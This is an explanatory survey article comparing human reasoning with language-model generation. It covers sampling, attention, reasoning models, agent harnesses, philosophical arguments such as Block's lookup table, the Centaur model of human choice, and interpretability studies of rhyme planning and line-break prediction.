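# Does human reasoning differ fundamentally from language-model output? Executive function, world models, dream logic and error

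## What is being compared: human goal-directed thought and language-model generation

Whether human reasoning differs fundamentally from the output of language models is a question in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text, and most models in use are then trained to follow instructions and solve problems. Some argue that these models only produce plausible text, whereas people reason. Others reply that much human thought is also plausible continuation, as when people finish familiar phrases, repeat opinions they have heard, or drift from one association to the next.

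Both sides of the comparison vary widely. "Human thought" includes both checking a proof and daydreaming on a bus. "Language model" includes both a 2019 text generator and a 2026 software agent that works on a program for hours.

### How a language model generates a sentence

A language model works on tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. The paper's English-to-German translation system had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens.

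Suppose that the text so far is "The kettle has boiled, so I will make some". This text is the context, everything the model can read while it produces the next token. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and ends with one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores z into probabilities p:

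pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the vocabulary had only four tokens, with invented scores of 5 for "tea", 3.5 for "coffee", 2 for "soup" and 1 for "pasta", the probabilities would be about 77, 17, 4 and 1 per cent.

A separate piece of software then picks a token. It can always take the most probable one, or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case "coffee" comes up about once in six runs. Developers often restrict the random draw. Top-k sampling, which OpenAI used for the samples in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), discards all but the k most probable tokens. With k set to 2, "tea" rises to 82 per cent and "soup" and "pasta" are excluded. Developers can also divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 0.7, with all four words included, "tea" rises to 88 per cent.

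The software adds the chosen token to the context and runs the network again on the longer text. After "tea", the next draws may give "for", "everyone" and a full stop. Generation ends when a draw produces an end-of-text marker. Each chosen token stays in the context. If the draw had given "pasta" instead of "tea", every later token would depend on a text containing "pasta", and the only way to fix it would be to write a correction later.

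Language models are trained on existing text. At each position, the network computes probabilities for the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next token more probable. The adjustment also affects the calculations at earlier positions that the prediction drew on, so the network can learn to compute something at one word that is useful only many words later. The fact that a model writes one token at a time therefore doesn't show how far ahead its internal computation reaches.

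### Attention in transformers and in people

The operation that carries information from one token to another inside a transformer is called attention. For every token the network computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the key of each token up to that point by multiplying them (a dot product), scales the results, and applies a softmax to get weights that add up to 1. The output for the current token is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Vaswani and colleagues write the operation for all tokens at once as

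Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where dₖ is the length of the key vectors. At the word "some" in the example, the weights might be 0.5 on "kettle", 0.3 on "boiled" and 0.2 spread over the rest. The new vector for "some" would then consist largely of information about hot water, at the very point where the next word is due. The 2017 model ran eight such operations side by side in each attention layer, with a small network after them that processed each position separately.

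Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, defines human attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources. To follow one voice in a crowded room, a guest gives up most of what the other voices are saying. Transformer attention, by contrast, has no obvious signal from the task that selects what to process, as Lindsay describes it. It mainly builds a good encoding of each word from the words around it. Its closest psychological counterpart may be priming, in which people recognise "doctor" faster after "hospital" than after "school".

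Some researchers think transformer attention and human attention share more than a name. Richard Lewis, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, studies transformers as models of memory in reading. According to Sutton, in *What AI is teaching us about the human mind*, the models' retrieval patterns predict how long readers' eyes rest on particular words, although nobody trained the models to do this. König and Negrello (2026), in *The neuroscience of transformers*, go further and map queries, keys and values onto the layers of the cerebral cortex. They offer the mapping as a hypothesis and list where it fails. For example, the cortex is full of feedback loops, while a single pass through a transformer runs in one direction. The eye-movement result supports a resemblance to memory retrieval, but it isn't evidence that a transformer concentrates. In the comparisons reviewed in *Through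 the Looking Glass*, the match between attention weights and human gaze varied with the architecture and the layer.

### Four systems under one name

Raschka notes in *Components of A Coding Agent* that people often treat the model, its reasoning behaviour and the agent product as one thing. People debating human reasoning do the same, and they usually mix in a fourth system, the base model.

A base model is a network trained only to predict text. OpenAI's GPT-2, announced in 2019, was a base model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. A base model continues whatever kind of document its context resembles. Given a question, it may produce an answer or a list of further questions, since web pages contain both.

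Instruction training changes what counts as a good continuation. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues observed that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts, and trained the base model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the reward model scored whole responses, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more probable.

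Evaluators preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to a GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Much of that gain probably came from drawing out abilities GPT-3 already had, because Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 could also summarise code and answer questions about it when prompted more carefully. A base model may therefore fail a test that it has the ability to pass, because it does not treat the text as a test.

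A reasoning model is a language model trained further, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company trained one from a base model. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of a set of problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and a program checked the final answers. Each attempt's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then made the tokens in right attempts more probable and those in wrong ones less probable. Another reward covered the layout of the response, but no reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

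During this training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average human competitor's score. The responses also grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the model began to write "wait" and go back over earlier steps. DeepSeek-AI presents this growth as the model's own development, which is mostly fair, but the researchers doubled the permitted length late in training, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point. DeepSeek-AI also trained the released version, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning, so the tone of its reasoning is partly a design choice.

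A reasoning model still produces one token at a time from a probability distribution, so "next-token predictor" describes how it generates text. The phrase describes its training less well, because reinforcement learning rewards the model for reaching the right answer rather than for matching the next token of an existing text.

The fourth system is an agent, a model inside a harness. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, point out that a language model alone has no continuing loop of action. The harness is the software that supplies one. It sends the model a prompt, carries out the action named in the output, such as running a test on a program, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. It also stores notes between calls, restricts what the model's outputs can change, and ends the run. *What makes a harness a harness*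 (2026) reports that Claude Code's documentation describes the coding product as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

The harness can change results considerably while the model stays the same. Gertler and colleagues cite a benchmark of 50 programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2 per cent in one harness and 12 per cent in another. This sixfold ratio deserves little weight, because it reflects one task against six and the comparison did not equalise computing effort. A controlled comparison provides better evidence. With the same model and the same 169 tasks, one package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. The boundary between model and harness is not always sharp, since developers train some models with a particular harness in mind.

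### Directed thought, habit and mind wandering

Human thought also needs to be sorted into kinds. In goal-directed thought, a thinker selects and corrects their thoughts according to an aim they hold. Someone planning a weekend away does this when they notice that the train arrives after the hotel desk closes and look for an earlier one. Such thinking takes effort, for example when someone has to bring their mind back to a dull lecture.

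A habit is a response that a familiar situation triggers whether or not the person still wants the result. The standard test for habit, called devaluation, comes from animal research. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, then makes the food undesirable and checks whether the rat keeps pressing. If the rat stops, it was pressing to get the food, but if it continues, the pressing was a habit.

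The test has been difficult to use in people. Several laboratories trained volunteers to press keys for snacks, let them eat one snack until they were full, and found that many kept pressing for it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these volunteers still wanted the food. They ran a version with money, in which one of the two outcomes later meant losing money, and analysed 107 students who had trained for one day or three. Longer training did not make responses more habitual, and most students adjusted at once. Habit-like presses were more likely among students who had misunderstood the new rule. Habits do appear in other experiments that force people to respond very fast. The same key press can therefore come from habit or goal-directed choice, and an observer cannot tell which from a single press.

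Mind wandering is a shift of thought away from the demands of a current, purposeful activity. *Why do we think?* puts it at an estimated 25 to 47 per cent of waking thought. People sometimes let their minds wander on purpose, and mind wandering is not simply the opposite of directed thought. In *Phenomenology of the stream of thought*, Sheth, Doswell and colleagues (2026) had roughly 700 participants look at a blank screen and asked them about once a minute whether their thoughts had been moving freely and whether they had been directing them. Of 32,381 reports, 65 per cent described freely moving thought and 33 per cent directed thought, while 12 per cent described both at once and 14 per cent neither. The participants were told to let their thoughts unfold, so the figures are a poor guide to how people think at work. The overlap is more useful, because it fits cases such as planning a trip,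 where a person can keep to the task while ideas about where to go and whom to invite come up unbidden.

Dual-process theories, common in popular writing on the subject, make a coarser division between quick, automatic processing and slow, effortful processing. Most adults can say at once what two coffees at three euros each will cost, but they have to work to split a bill of 87 euros among six people, and they lose their place if somebody talks to them. Critics reply that speed, low effort and lack of awareness do not reliably occur together, so the two labels may mark the ends of a scale rather than two separate systems. The division also cuts across the earlier one, since a cook's quick pinch of salt serves a goal and a long reverie may not.

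Chandra Sripada, a psychiatrist and philosopher whom Sutton interviewed, believes that language models have developed a similar split between automatic processing and processing that draws on patterns in the prompt. Sripada found this surprising, having assumed that evolution had built the two-part structure into the brain. Sripada gives no measurements in the interview, so for now the parallel is a research proposal.

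### GPT-2 and the origin of the question

The question took its present form in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. Its samples could stay coherent for a page or more, but they also repeated themselves, changed subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. That same month, Constantin (2019), in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, remarked how naturally such text reads to someone who is only skimming, which led to the comparison with inattentive people. But GPT-2 was a base model, and what was true of it may not apply to later systems. The objection that a model has only learned to imitate text fits GPT-2 but not DeepSeek's reasoning model, which was rewarded for correct answers. A model that retains nothing between sessions on its own can do so once a harness stores its notes. It is just as easy to credit a model with too much. When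 an agent repairs a program after a failed test, it succeeds partly because of the software that ran the test, so its score is weak evidence of what the model can do alone. The choice of human matters too, since a person checking a proof will look very different from GPT-2, but a person half listening to a lecture may not.

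## What would make a difference fundamental

"Differs fundamentally" can mean several things, and people on both sides of the dispute switch between them. A difference in behaviour would mean that people can solve problems that models cannot, or the reverse. Tests can settle that, although the answer changes with each generation of models. A difference in procedure would mean that people and models reach their answers through different steps, even when the answers agree. A difference in machinery is about what each is made of, and nobody disputes that brain cells differ from computer chips. There is also a difference in learning history, since a child learns to talk while handling objects and getting replies from other people, whereas a base model learns from written text. The boldest claim is that models have a limit that no further training could remove.

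None of these implies another. Two pupils can learn long division from different teachers and end up using the same steps, so a difference in history does not prove a difference in procedure. Training a network to predict text does not determine what kind of procedure it will develop to do so.

Whether a limit is permanent also depends on what one counts as the system. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, cite theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal showing that a transformer cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass through its layers. Training cannot remove that limit. But it applies much less to a model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, because the model makes a new pass for every token and each pass can build on the last.

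### Marr's three levels and a simple sum

The neuroscientist David Marr, in the 1982 book *Vision*, proposed explaining any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level is the problem the system solves (despite its name, it does not refer to the steps of a computation). The algorithmic level is the procedure the system uses and how it represents what it works on. The implementational level is how that procedure and those representations are physically realised.

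Suppose a child, an abacus user and a calculator each add 27 and 48. All three get 75 and would get other sums right too, so they solve the same problem.

The child works on paper from the right. Seven and eight make 15, so the child writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 2, 4 and 1 to get 7 in the tens column.

The abacus user has a Japanese abacus, on which each column has one bead worth five and four beads worth one. To add 48 to 27, the user sets up 27 and starts from the left. The tens column doesn't have enough single beads to add four to the two, so the user adds the five-bead and removes one single bead, which makes 6. To add eight to the seven in the ones column, the user takes away two and adds a ten. That leaves 7 tens and 5 ones, or 75.

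A calculator that works in binary stores 27 as 11011 and 48 as 110000. Its circuits add the two column by column and produce 1001011, which is 64 + 8 + 2 + 1, or 75.

Many pocket calculators store each decimal digit separately. Such a calculator adds 7 and 8, keeps the 5 and carries the 1, much as the child does. Its procedure is closer to the child's than the abacus user's is, even though the child and the abacus user both have human brains.

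An observer who sees only "75" cannot tell the procedures apart, but mistakes and timing give clues. A child who writes down both digits of 15 instead of carrying the 1 gets 615, an error that is hard to make on an abacus. The sum needs one carry in decimal and two in binary, so if carrying were slow, it would delay the two kinds of calculator by different amounts. For the same reason, researchers compare the mistakes of people and models as well as their scores.

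The physical level matters less to this dispute than people sometimes suppose. Millière and Rathkopf point out that if we define an ability partly by the biological material that carries it out, computers lack it by definition and no experiment could bear on the question. They recommend comparing the procedures that people and models use. The physical level may matter more for consciousness. Some philosophers hold that any system with the right internal organisation would have experiences, and others that only a living brain, or something very like one, could have them. The two camps could agree that a model reasons exactly as people do and still disagree about whether it is conscious.

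### Block's lookup-table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block made the best-known argument that right answers alone do not show thinking. He was attacking the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

Block imagines a typed conversation lasting an hour. English has a finite number of words and people can type only so fast, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A very large team lists all those in which one party's replies are sensible. Each time somebody types a sentence, a machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine always has a sensible reply, but Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster", because the people who wrote the list did all the thinking. Block concludes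 that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine Block calls psychologism.

In a similar example, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other. Anyone who learns of the method stops taking the games as evidence that Jones is good at chess.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the lookup machine. Block estimates that an hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, each drawn from about 10¹⁵ meaningful ones, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates 10⁴⁰⁰ entries for conversations of only 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. Block replies that the argument is about the concept of intelligence, so the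 machine only has to be logically possible. That is a fair defence, but it limits what the argument can show about real systems. A model with a trillion parameters has only 10¹² adjustable numbers, so if it responds sensibly throughout long conversations that nobody has had before, it cannot be looking them all up.

Some researchers in artificial intelligence would repair the definition by requiring a system to respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Block answers that this amounts to accepting psychologism, since it puts a condition on what happens inside the system. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects Block's conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour itself shows its lack of intelligence and that the example supports a version of behaviourism.

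Block's conclusion is also narrower than people sometimes think. Psychologism rules out certain procedures, such as reading replies off a list, but it does not require an intelligent being to think as humans do. Block imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds turn out to work quite differently from ours. Denying that they are intelligent, he writes, would be "crude human chauvinism".

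Whether language models work like the list is then a question for experiment. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates the difference with multiplication. A table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, but a method for multiplying can produce one. Nanda and colleagues studied small transformers trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) recounts that the network first memorised answers, then learned a general method, and finally discarded the memorised answers. This shows that training can produce a real procedure, but because the network does only one task, it does not show how much of a large model's ability depends on such procedures. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, surveyed the wider evidence and gave a "broadly negative answer",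 with qualifications, to the question of whether language models are approximate lookup tables.

### Rules for a fair comparison

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system does on a given test, from competence, what it can do under suitable conditions. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a student who passes by cheating and another who knows the material but fails out of nerves. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers mostly apply it in one direction, suspecting that a model's successes are tricks but taking its failures at face value.

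Models sometimes fail because of the form of the question. Hu and Frank asked models which is the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences directly, without asking a question. Models often showed a better grasp of grammar in these probabilities than in their answers. Answering questions about grammar is a separate skill, which a small child who speaks correctly may also lack.

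Unequal preparation can distort a comparison too. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people. Unequal working time can have the same effect. Someone who cannot do a multiplication mentally may manage it with pen and paper, and reasoning models solve more hard problems when they can write more tokens before answering.

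This line of defence can go too far, as a dispute over letter puzzles shows. In these puzzles, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ. Webb and colleagues reported that models matched or beat the average person on puzzles of this kind. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting letter positions, which models did badly unless they could run a program. They may be right, but people have to keep track of positions too. If a defender can blame every failure on a side demand, no test could count against the model. A better approach is to remove the suspected obstacle, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the failure disappears.

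Researchers can also judge other minds against an inflated picture of human ability, an error for which the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation". In grammar tests, according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), this could mean expecting near-perfect scores from a model while ignoring people's mistakes. The remedy is to test people on the same items under the same conditions and compare the model's scores with theirs.

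Millière and Rathkopf describe a bias they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a procedure cannot be genuine unless it is the human one. In their example, a model that has memorised a table of sums is not competent at addition, but a model with a general method is, even if no person adds that way. The claim that models think as people do depends on a separate question, whether the method is the one people use.

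### The claim that models only imitate judgement

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, defended the sceptical position in *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (Scientific American, May 2026). He compares a language model to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but has never encountered a body.

In one experiment, Quattrociocchi and colleagues asked 50 people and six language models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. Even when the ratings were similar, the models' justifications reflected patterns of wording, while the people's referred to outside facts, earlier events or experience. In other experiments, on moral dilemmas, the models produced fluent reasoning about what would have happened if circumstances had been different. Quattrociocchi regards this as pattern completion and concludes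 that models often match people "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning".

The credibility experiment is evidence about what the justifications contained. Drawing conclusions about how the ratings were produced requires assuming that a justification reveals how its writer arrived at the rating. But a model can write a justification that has little to do with the computation that produced its answer, and people often misdescribe the causes of their own choices. The essay also doesn't name the six models, so readers can't tell whether the result applies to reasoning models.

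Quattrociocchi also writes that "where a human judges, a model correlates". This mixes two levels of description. "Judging" names the problem the person is solving, while "correlating" describes how the model might solve it. A neuroscientist could describe a reader's brain entirely in terms of cells exciting one another, without mentioning judging. A fair comparison would compare the reader's procedure with the model's, which requires evidence from inside the model or from carefully varied tests.

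Another premise, that a model cannot check its output against the world, is true of a model that only receives a prompt and writes a reply, but not of an agent whose harness runs a program and returns the error message, or looks up a source and adds it to the context. The stronger claim that a model "cannot represent truth in the first place" is about its internal states, so agreement or disagreement over news ratings cannot establish it.

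A doctor has learned partly by feeling for swellings and watching patients recover, and a model trained on text has not. This difference probably matters more for some subjects than for others. Most people know about the French Revolution only from what they have read or been told, and they can still judge a claim about it sensibly. There is more reason to doubt a model's judgement of how a painful abdomen feels to the touch, because doctors learn this through hands-on experience.

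### Centaur and the prediction of human choices

Similar answers can come from different procedures, but a much closer match across many tasks might seem better evidence of similar thinking. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to produce such a match. The researchers collected 160 psychology experiments, in which some 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices, and rewrote them as text. Typically, a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, and the text gives the points won or lost each time. The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model, to predict the participants' choices, and named the result Centaur. They left the original weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15 per cent of the total.

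They scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. On people left out of its training data, Centaur averaged 0.44, against 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64, 56 and 57 per cent for the actual choice. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

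Centaur had trained on a game about spaceships searching for treasure, and it also predicted people's choices in a version about magic carpets. It did better than Llama on a logical reasoning experiment, although its training data contained no such experiments. Its internal activity also predicted brain scans of people playing the carpet game better after the training than before. Binz and colleagues regard Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

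Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that nobody had subjected Centaur to severe tests, that it lacks the most basic limits of human thinking, and that successful prediction is not explanation. Memory for digits is one such limit. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, according to a news story in Science quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025). A transformer has every digit available in its context, whereas a person has to keep the list in mind and soon starts to lose it. The two may perform similarly on short lists but differently on long ones, because the human limit comes from how human memory works.

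Another problem is that a model can predict behaviour well without being able to produce it. Suppose a person presses the left button 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying and presses the right button 50 times. The rule "same again" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a system that acted on the rule would never switch. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, ran a similar test in which one option paid off 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, until the odds reversed after 50 trials. The models had to predict the choices of a simple learning program. Centaur predicted them better than Llama did, but when it played the game itself it adapted less well, and in some runs it kept choosing the losing option to the end.

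The two groups disagree about another gambling task, which measures whether people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues looked at how its choices changed from turn to turn and did not find the human pattern. The turn-by-turn comparison is more informative because different strategies can produce similar totals.

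Critics have also questioned whether Centaur takes the task into account at all. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four experiments with an order always to choose the letter J. Centaur's predictions got worse but were still better than those of the specialised models. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. The result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because Centaur's task was to predict a participant, and the transcript showed that the participant was not always pressing J. A human observer given the same task would also have ignored the order.

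Oh and Gobet (2026) report a broader test in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained smaller models on the same data and removed different parts of the text in 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84 per cent of their advantage over guessing. When the researchers also replaced what participants had seen and won with vague phrases such as "some points", the models predicted worse than chance. The models were evidently using the content of the experiments and not just repeating patterns in past choices. But a score below chance suggests that the altered text also misled them, so the result may exaggerate how much they relied on that content.

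Oh and Gobet found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur at predicting people's behaviour on the kinds of experiment in the training data. Larger models did better only on unfamiliar experiments. If such a small model predicts people equally well, a good score on familiar tasks is weak evidence that a system can think through a problem as a person would. Oh and Gobet recommend using such models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, from which psychologists can tell how much their own theories are still missing.

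*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) explains that a serious theory of memory rules out some results, such as people remembering long lists of words better than short ones. Centaur's method could fit data showing that pattern as readily as data showing the opposite, because it learns whatever regularities the data contain.

Binz and colleagues show that prediction can still help uncover a procedure. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Given the data, DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break a tie. The researchers turned this into a formal model and examined the choices that Centaur predicted correctly but the new model did not. In those cases, people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised model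 that weighed expert reliability and the majority view together fitted the data as well as Centaur did, and a psychologist could read and test its steps.

A language model can also become better at solving problems while its choices become less like people's. Oh and Gobet cite a 2026 study by Binz and a larger group, which found that post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model, makes language models' behaviour less like people's.

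## Prediction in brains and in language models

The most familiar argument for a fundamental difference between people and language models starts from how the models learn. It runs in four steps:

1. Developers train a language model to predict the next token.
2. Predicting the next token is therefore all that the model does when it runs.
3. Such prediction requires only statistics about which words tend to follow which.
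4. Reasoning requires more than that, so the model does not reason.

The statement that language models are trained to predict the next token is true of base models but incomplete for models that developers also reward for correct answers. The inference from how a model is trained to how it works is weaker, because "predicting the next token" describes the model's output and doesn't specify how the model produces it. A reader could predict the last line of a detective story from the author's favourite phrases or by working out who did it. Whether word statistics are enough therefore depends on what happens inside the model, which experiments can test. The argument also assumes that predicting and reasoning exclude each other, but an astronomer who calculates the date of an eclipse does both.

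### Alexander's reply

The writer Scott Alexander answered the argument in February 2026, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. The journalist Kelsey Piper had pointed out that developers also train models in other ways, and commenters had objected that these were extra layers on a machine that basically predicts tokens. Alexander replies that the objection confuses how a system was shaped with what it does.

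Evolution shaped human beings for survival and reproduction, but someone working on a maths problem is not thinking about reproduction. Within a lifetime, Alexander continues, the brain learns largely by predicting the next piece of sensory input and adjusting itself when it is wrong. A child learns to add partly because addition lets the child correctly predict the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". An adult doing a sum doesn't feel that they are predicting anything. In AI, companies take the place of evolution, and next-token prediction takes the place of predicting sensory input. Both kinds of learning produce procedures for particular tasks, which run on low-level machinery that would look strange.

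This is a good answer to the inference from how a model is trained to how it works. It doesn't establish that the procedures inside a model amount to reasoning, because the same training can produce either a sound method or a shallow trick. The answer also relies on a theory of the brain that neuroscientists dispute. The claims about models and brains need separate evidence.

### Planning a rhyme

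*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised, writing most of the second line and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or planned, choosing a rhyme first and writing towards it.

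A model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers, and a single artificial neuron usually contributes to many unrelated tasks. So the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's calculations using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at any moment, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a rhyming sound. The researchers traced how the features influenced one another and found that those for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

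Finding a future word in a model's activity does not prove that the model is planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer could read its future output from its present state, although the task needs no plan. A model may also carry information that it never uses.

For this reason Lindsey and colleagues changed the activity to see how it affected the output. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They then suppressed both words and added a "green" feature from another poem, at one position in the text at a time. This changed the last word only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. The model usually rewrote the rest of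 the line to fit. In a couplet about boxes of books, for instance, it described shelves of stories that were "vibrant and green".

The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed planning in the others, or the model may not always plan. They estimate that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, so the published cases are selected successes.

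*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) later repeated the carrot couplet on a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, using a different method. The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe its internal activity in words and another to turn such descriptions back into activity. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They edited it to refer to a mouse, a house and cheese, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's activity at the line break. The change worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

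Results from open models, whose weights anyone can download, are less uniform. Hanna and Ameisen count something as planning only if an internal representation both causes a later word and shapes the words leading up to it. Their simplest test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to settle on "accountant" before it can choose "an" over "a". The 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen-3 chose "an" correctly more than 80 per cent of the time, while the two smallest versions always chose "a". Switching off the "accountant" features made successful models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening such features fivefold helped models that had failed. But the Qwen-3 models showed little planning in couplets. The researchers could change the rhyme, but the words before it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had.

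Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a conclusion more favourable to planning after testing 23 open models. They averaged a model's activity at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at the end of a new first line. One model had followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when pushed towards rhymes with "night". The researchers also removed the first line and the last word of such couplets and asked the model to supply the missing word. Every model produced the planned rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words must have been leading towards it. The two groups may disagree partly because Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and continued to push the model towards the new rhyme, which could produce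 the rhyme whatever words came before it.

A model can also rhyme without having settled on a rhyme at the line break, by using the last word of the first line when it needs the sound. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, switched to the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of its lines. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched, although the researchers could read the coming rhyme from the models' activity at that point. Those two models changed their rhyme when the researchers instead altered the last word of the first line. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, made a similar replacement at the line break in models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin regards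 this as limiting where the Claude finding applies, not refuting it.

Some language models trained to predict the next token select a word a line ahead and write towards it, so training on prediction does not rule out this kind of planning. Other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, produce acceptable couplets with less planning.

### Counting characters to end a line

Old emails and court rulings often have lines of fixed width. A person typing such a text can see the margin, but a language model receives tokens with no lengths marked. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku still predicts where the next line break will come.

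In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide. The current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the line has to break. Some of the model's attention operations add up the lengths of the tokens since the last break, and others work out the width of earlier lines. The model represents each of these quantities as a position along a curve. Further attention operations estimate the space left by rotating one curve against the other so that they line up when the count is just short of the width. Late in the network, the model combines that estimate with the length of the word it is about to write and predicts either the word or a line break.

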